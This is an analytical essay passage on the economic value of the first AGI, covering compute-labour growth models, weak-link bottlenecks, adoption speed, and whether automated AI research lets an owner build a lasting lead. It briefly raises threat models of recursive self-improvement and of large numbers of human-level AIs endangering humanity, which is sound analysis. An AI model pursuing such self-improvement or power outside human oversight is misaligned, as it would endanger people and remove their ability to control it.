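If computation keeps growing without limit, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Suppose only people produced energy while computers did everything else. Energy would become extremely valuable, because its supply would stay fixed while the supply of everything else grew. At some point it would be worth using computers to produce energy, however much computation that took.

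When computers can do all the bottleneck work, computation and human labour simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now all the computation available, H is the computation that would be needed to replace everyone's work, and A is how much output each unit of computation yields. Output is then linear in computation, so adding the same amount of computation always adds the same amount of output. There are no diminishing returns.

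The formula also shows why the first AGI might have little effect at first. Suppose that human labour counts for 100 units, and that the computation available for AGI counts for 1 when it arrives. If computation grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective computation, total output goes like this:

| Years after AGI | Human labour | Computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
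| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

An economist who looked only at the first row could reasonably conclude that the equivalence argument was right.

Restrepo's own figures suggest an even smaller start. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The world has eight billion people, so humans would far outnumber AIs in the headcount in step 4. But if computation grew tenfold a year, it would overtake that of all human brains in about five to seven years. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, and at that rate it would take between seven and eleven years. An AI may also need much less computation than a brain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,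 reports an upper bound of nearly two billion agents that could soon run on cheap models, though these would not all be human-level.

People would still earn wages in this economy. An hour of work would be worth as much as the computation it saved, and Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. Wages would stop rising while output kept growing, though, so labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. In a second version of the model, computers also do the scientific work. Technological progress then depends on the growth of computation instead of population, so it can continue even if the population shrinks, but it doesn't lead to infinite growth.

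These results are about the long run, and Restrepo assumes that computation keeps growing without limit and that AGI can do physical work by controlling machines. Our definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system that can design a house but can't build one would meet our definition but not Restrepo's. With such a system, people might go on doing some of the bottleneck work for years.

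### The case that scarce work limits everything else

That possibility is the basis of the best economic case for the equivalence argument. Suppose half of all work is thinking and half is physical, and that neither can easily replace the other. A simple formula for output is

Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K),

where L is now the amount of thinking and K the amount of physical work. At the start, both are 1, so output is 1. If AI increases only the thinking, output rises as follows:

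| Thinking (L) | Physical work (K) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Output never more than doubles, however much thinking there is. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. If architects could design a million houses a day, the number built would still depend on the builders. The bottom row is closer to Restrepo's case, where both kinds of work can grow.

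Economists call the scarce tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of economic growth around them. Jones illustrates the idea in a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive".

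Weak links supply the equivalence argument's missing reason why extra thinking would be worth little. They apply at any level of intelligence, so they would limit a superintelligence that couldn't do physical work as much as they would limit a human-level AI.

But even a doubling would be one of the largest economic changes in history if cheap AI made it happen in ten years. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double. The ceiling on output also depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI could do a share w of it without limit, output could rise by a factor of 1/(1 − w). Unlimited supplies of something that made up 2% of the economy would add about 2% to output, while a machine that could do 90% of all work could raise output tenfold.

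The ceiling is even more sensitive to how easily one kind of work can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The formula above is the case where σ is 0.5. If AI again increases only half of the work, the limits for other values are very different:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
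| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution well below 1, and cite a study that estimated 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. That estimate supports a low ceiling on the first AGI's economic value, but it describes an economy in which machines couldn't think. Nobody knows how well plentiful thinking could make up for scarce physical work. Better planning, for example, can save bricklayers time but can't replace the physical work of laying bricks.

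Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their account, a business gains little when it first replaces a person with a machine, because it switches when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people. Similarly, an AGI that cost exactly as much as its human equivalent would be worth almost nothing on its first day, but the work it took over would then keep getting cheaper.

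Jones and Tonetti's forecasts range widely. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps speeding up until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, and the result means that the model has run out of weak links. These numbers are provisional and rest partly on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year.

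*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of a talk by Jones sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario it discusses reaches 13%. The post attributes the difference to automation happening earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

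Restrepo would agree with Jones and Tonetti that a single missing task can hold back the whole economy. His model describes what happens after machines can do all the necessary tasks, while theirs covers mainly the decades before. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) says that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. A first AGI that could do nearly all cognitive work would remove a great many of them at once. How much growth followed would depend on how soon robots, or people directed by AI, could do the remaining tasks.

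### Adoption

Businesses also have to start using the machine. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will determine how quickly AI affects the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades, because businesses have to change how they work, employees have to learn new skills, and regulators and customers want to know that a product is safe.

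Their best example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric power did little for factories' productivity. Many owners simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory around the flow of work.

Genewein and colleagues describe a view in which even AGI's effects, though possibly profound, would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for society to adapt. This view is more moderate than the equivalence argument. It accepts that AI can be very valuable but denies that the arrival of AGI would be a sudden turning point.

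Software offers a good test, because developers adopted AI early and can distribute their products instantly. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

We can use Amdahl's law to estimate roughly how much of the work of producing a release was writing code. At the top of the range, coding activity was 2.8 times as high as before, and releases were 1.3 times as high. Those numbers fit if writing code used to be about 36% of the work. Even unlimited code would then have raised releases by only 56%, because somebody would still have had to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for users. This is only an illustration, since the 180% increase in coding activity is the largest effect they found and some of the extra code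 may not have been meant for release.

The study is good evidence about AI that does part of a job, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could also do the testing and planning. Still, AGI would not give customers more time to try new programs, and a thousand new note-taking apps would add little if most people want only one. The result for downloads might therefore not improve nearly as much.

Genewein and colleagues expect a much larger change, which they call "cognitive industrialization". They start from the work that AI can already do at great expense. If the cost of that work falls by three-quarters each year, a job that needs a billion dollars of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At that rate, OpenAI's $2.7 million fluid-flow proof would cost less than $3 after ten years. Many kinds of thinking would become a standard product that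 customers could buy from any supplier, much as factories turned handmade cloth into a commodity.

This doesn't require AI to improve further, so it could happen even if nobody built an AGI. Genewein and colleagues say it could also happen more slowly. The most useful work might keep requiring larger and more expensive models, particularly in fields such as cyber-defence, where attackers would have the same cheap tools. Laboratories might use most of the new computation for their own research. The tasks that still needed people would become bottlenecks.

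Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all those prices and still expect slow change, since electricity was cheap long before most factories used it well. But part of the delay they expect comes from people having to learn how to use a new tool, and an AGI could do some of that learning. It could study a company's records, suggest a new way to organise the work and train the staff. It could also run a new company, which would have no old routines to change. The first large effects will probably come in businesses like software, where a new company run this way would need very little besides customers, while a new hospital would still need a licence, a building and patients who trusted it.

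## What the first AGI would be worth to whoever has it

The first AGI could matter little to the economy for a year or two (step 5 of the equivalence argument) and still matter a lot to the company or country that has it. An owner's advantage depends on what its rivals have, and no rival can put all of the world's eight billion people to work on its own plans, because they work for millions of different employers.

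The usual argument that the first AGI would give its owner an advantage has three steps. The owner could immediately run a large, skilled workforce of AIs. It could assign that workforce to AI research. Faster research would then turn a short head start into a larger lead in capability. This argument requires the AI to surpass people only in speed and numbers.

### From a workforce to a lead

Suppose a laboratory with 3,000 staff builds a human-level AI and can run 100,000 copies of it. If λ is 0.5, so that four workers do twice the work of one, the copies would do as much as 316 people whose work never overlapped. By the same formula, the human staff do as much as 55. The copies would add nearly six times the existing staff's output, even after losing most of their effort to duplication and coordination. If the copies were expensive at first, the laboratory could reserve them for the work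 it valued most. Holden Karnofsky thinks that enough human-level AIs could be dangerous to humanity through their numbers alone.

AI research is an obvious use for the first AGI, because the laboratory already has the code, chips and experts, and any success improves the AGI itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, in a passage quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

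Good's argument is about a superintelligent machine, so it doesn't apply directly to the first AGI. The first AGI would have to get from its speed and from running as many copies the advantage that Good's machine gets from superior ability.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how fast that workforce could grow. They estimate that computation for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency improves about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AIs and humans each contribute one unit of research in the year they draw level, the total would be about 26 units a year later and about 626 the year after that. They conclude that the world would make a century of technological progress in under ten years. They worry about one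 owner having most of that research to itself, and recommend spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties.

The effect on a lead is simple to calculate. If an owner is ahead by a time t, and its research then runs at m times the old pace, it will have made m × t years of old-pace progress by the time a rival reaches the point where it started:

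| Lead in time | Lead in progress at twice the old pace | Lead in progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |

AI can improve a lot in five years. GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, came out only about four years before GPT-4, which could answer questions about science and law.

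A six-month lead could also matter a great deal in weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of the past century compressed into ten years. Only about 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, so a rival six months behind would have barely started when the leader finished. But their thought experiment speeds up uranium plants as well as physicists. A laboratory that made five years of progress in AI would not have advanced as far in weapons, because somebody would still have to build and test them.

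The best-known forecast of such a lead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected that automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of even a few months over a rival country might be decisive in a war. At the end of 2026, the forecast looks right about the direction, since AI is already speeding up AI research. The tenfold pace remains untested, because Aschenbrenner expected it only after AI could do a researcher's whole job.

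### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose data on task lengths Ord used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

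METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025. METR measured a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. With a speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, a six-month lead would be worth between about eight months and a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

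METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. People still did the most important work. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described signs that this might change soon.

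Outsiders can't check the central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, and it suggests that the company thinks rivals could catch up faster if they knew what it knows.

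The public figures also have several weaknesses. Estimates from the benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the company's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Even a true doubling might not extend to "messy" work, where nobody can grade the result automatically.

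METR also studied only one company, so it could not show that Anthropic's lead was growing. Other developers may have sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which every leading developer now builds. If the leader moves at twice the old pace and its rival at one and a half times, the gap grows each year by only half a year of progress at the old pace.

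Rivals may not know how far behind they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace; the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this in November. If that pattern continues, the first AGI could be at work inside a laboratory for months before competitors or governments hear of it.

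### Why ten times the effort may bring twice the progress

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not make a test run finish sooner. Cotra (2026) works out what METR's estimate implies about this limit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress in AI comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. If total progress is to double to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so work on algorithms has to go three times as fast.

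That work depends in turn on researchers and on computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model both matter equally, and the rate of progress in algorithms is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty. She raises her guess to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new one takes more work. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a similar figure of about twelve. Cotra stresses that a tenfold increase is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, and that Anthropic probably could not have achieved it however many people it hired.

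If Cotra is right, the bottleneck is already severe, since researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress. The same formula shows how much harder the tenfold pace in the forecasts would be:

| Overall progress | Required pace of work on algorithms | Required research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

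These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so the requirements would be higher. An owner with millions of human-level copies might still meet them. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory would need about 130,000 times as many workers to get 361 times the labour, or fewer if each copy ran faster.

The formula may be too generous, because it assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily one can replace the other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Under one set of assumptions, the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, which would let a laboratory replace computing power with labour easily. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate is near zero, and extra researchers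 would add almost nothing without extra chips. Data from four companies can't show which assumption is correct. The difference matters a great deal for the first AGI, because its owner would suddenly have plenty of labour but no more chips than before.

Amdahl's law also applies to the researchers' working day. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, argues that faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck that used to take half the time. An AGI would remove this limit because it could do the other half of the job too, but it could not remove the wait for chips.

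METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data that was holding back Anthropic's progress. This is evidence against the most pessimistic estimates, but Anthropic removed the details, and a bottleneck could still appear at five times the old pace even if there is none at twice that pace.

### Chollet's reply to Good

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, raised a different objection in a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion is implausible. In the central passage, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet observed that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He argued that civilisation does that work, through books, computers, institutions and countless people over long periods. In his view, even a superhuman AI would be one more contributor, and could not build its own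 successor alone any more than one of us could.

This resembles the equivalence argument and, like it, is right about a single human-level AI running at human speed. But the first AGI would start with what civilisation has already produced, including the scientific literature, the code of the model it runs on and a data centre. Nearly all the billions of brains in Chollet's sample lived before computers. Crivello adds that the AGI's owner could "flip a switch" and have a million more.

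In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero as one of his examples. The program learned Go by playing against itself, and within three days it surpassed the whole human tradition of the game. This shows that one system can overtake a civilisation at something. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games inside a data centre. AI research has no such rules, and each trial of a new training method can be expensive.

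Yudkowsky also mentions the chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He takes it as a sign that human minds combine poorly. The match supports his case if the AI is much more capable than the individual people it competes with, as Kasparov was. It counts against his case if the AI is only human-level, because the owner's copies would then be like the thousands of players. The copies would need to work together much better than people do, and experiments with teams of agents have so far had mixed results.

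Yudkowsky's most useful reply is to Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers are no faster. He guesses that progress might go 50 times faster, and that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up at most fivefold. Cotra's formula gives a similar answer for the fast researchers, about 32 times, which is the square root of a thousand. Both numbers are guesses, but it is hard to believe that faster thinking wouldn't speed up progress at all.

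In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet agreed that people can speed up any process of solving problems and that self-improving systems are real. But he argued that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, so growth does not explode. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives an example from Ramez Naam. Intel used computers running its own chips to design the next, faster generation, then used those chips to design the generation after that. This loop ran for decades and changed the world without causing explosive growth. Even with the loop, Intel lost its lead to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in the late 2010s.

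METR's findings partly support each view. A doubling in the pace of progress is hard to reconcile with Chollet's prediction that self-improvement would continue at a roughly linear rate. But the speedup was in a company with several thousand people and enormous computing resources, and METR did not find an AI improving itself alone. An owner benefits either way, because a laboratory that improves faster than its rivals has an advantage even if its AI still depends on the organisation around it.

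### Whether a lead would last

A rival that starts six months late and follows the same path stays six months behind, even as the owner's lead in capability grows. In the table of leads above, the owner is five years of progress ahead when the rival reaches AGI. If the rival's research then also speeds up tenfold, the rival will need another six months to get to where the owner was when the rival reached AGI. By then the owner will have made another five years of progress.

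What happens next depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker or slower. Suppose that the first improvement takes a laboratory twelve months, and a rival does exactly the same things six months later. The leader's advantage, in improvements completed, would then be:

| Time needed for each new improvement | Advantage after 12 months | Advantage after 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less than for the last | 0.5 | 3.1 |
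| The same | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% more than for the last | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the top row, the times never add up to more than 60 months however many improvements there are, so the model predicts infinitely many by the end of the fifth year, which no real process achieves. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any such growth long before it becomes infinite, but write that nobody knows when they will set in for automated AI research. A six-month lead is worth most if they set in late, because early frictions would stall the leader and let the rival catch up.

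Rivals also rarely stay a fixed distance behind, because they can learn from the leader. Employees change jobs, and a company that sells access to a model shows competitors what is possible. An owner can slow this by keeping its best model secret, but then it gives up the income from selling it.

That income can be large. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous source of money for Anthropic and the tool that is speeding up AI research. The essay reports a near-consensus among insiders that, by early 2026, Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents. This is close to the position described in the case for being first. But even with a lead in the most useful kind of AI, Anthropic lost some of the most prized results to OpenAI, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and found the faster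 Fourier transform in October.

### Whether AGI is the finishing line

All this assumes that there is a line to cross, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because everyone could see that the bomb worked, and its consequences were immediate. They argue that a company that announces an AGI will start a dispute about definitions. Even if the company is right, businesses and governments will have no particular reason to act differently the next day, because adoption is slow.

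They apply the same reasoning to the competition between the United States and China. In their view, Chinese companies were at most about a year behind on models but further behind on things that help a country use AI widely, such as cloud computing and workforce training. They therefore expected the advantage to go to the country that adopted AI best. They also distinguish capability from power, since a system that can plan a military campaign doesn't affect a war unless somebody lets it issue orders and command forces.

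This argument is convincing for whole countries but less so for AI companies. An AI company's researchers are the first users of the model they build, and they can use it for research without waiting for hospitals to buy it or regulators to approve it. METR's estimate suggests that such a company can gain a good deal within a year, while most other businesses are still working out what to use AI for.

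But the same estimate supports Kapoor and Narayanan on their main point. Anthropic's research sped up gradually, before anybody had an AGI. If AI already does a growing share of the work, the day it reaches human level at nearly everything may look much like the day before. The advantage belongs to whoever is ahead at the work that matters, and we can't tell who that is from a definition of AGI. A company could reach AGI first and have no advantage over a rival whose model is superhuman at AI research but poor at, say, remembering a conversation from last month.

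Reaching a clear milestone first also does not guarantee a lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. This gave it great influence but did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

### Chips or first place

The size of the workforce depends on chips, so a rival that reaches AGI second but has far more chips could overtake the first. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

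Suppose the owner of the smaller site builds a human-level AI first, and the owner of the larger one builds an equally good AI six months later. If the larger site can run a million copies, the smaller can run 70,000. With λ = 0.5 and Cotra's formula, the larger site would improve its algorithms about seven times as fast and cancel the six-month lead in about one month. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but with a gap in computing power this wide, the latecomer would win quickly under almost any reasonable ones. Even if extra copies added nothing to research, the larger site could run fourteen times as many experiments.

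Comparing two data centres gives only a rough idea of how two countries compare. Chinese companies have other sites and can rent chips abroad, and an American laboratory might have to share Colossus 2 with other users. An owner that kept its AGI secret could also use the six months to design better chips, although a factory to make them takes years to build. The companies closest to AGI are also among those with the most chips, so we can't tell from their success how much each advantage contributes.

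Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The gap is still a matter of months, and if it stayed that small, the first AGI would be the only one for less than a year. After that, any government or company could download a similar model without doing the research. The real gap is wider, because the comparison leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released. It could also grow if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

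Anyone who downloads the weights of a human-level AI for free still needs computers to run it. A small country with enough chips for a thousand copies would gain a thousand workers, while the owner of the largest data centre could run a million copies of the same AI.
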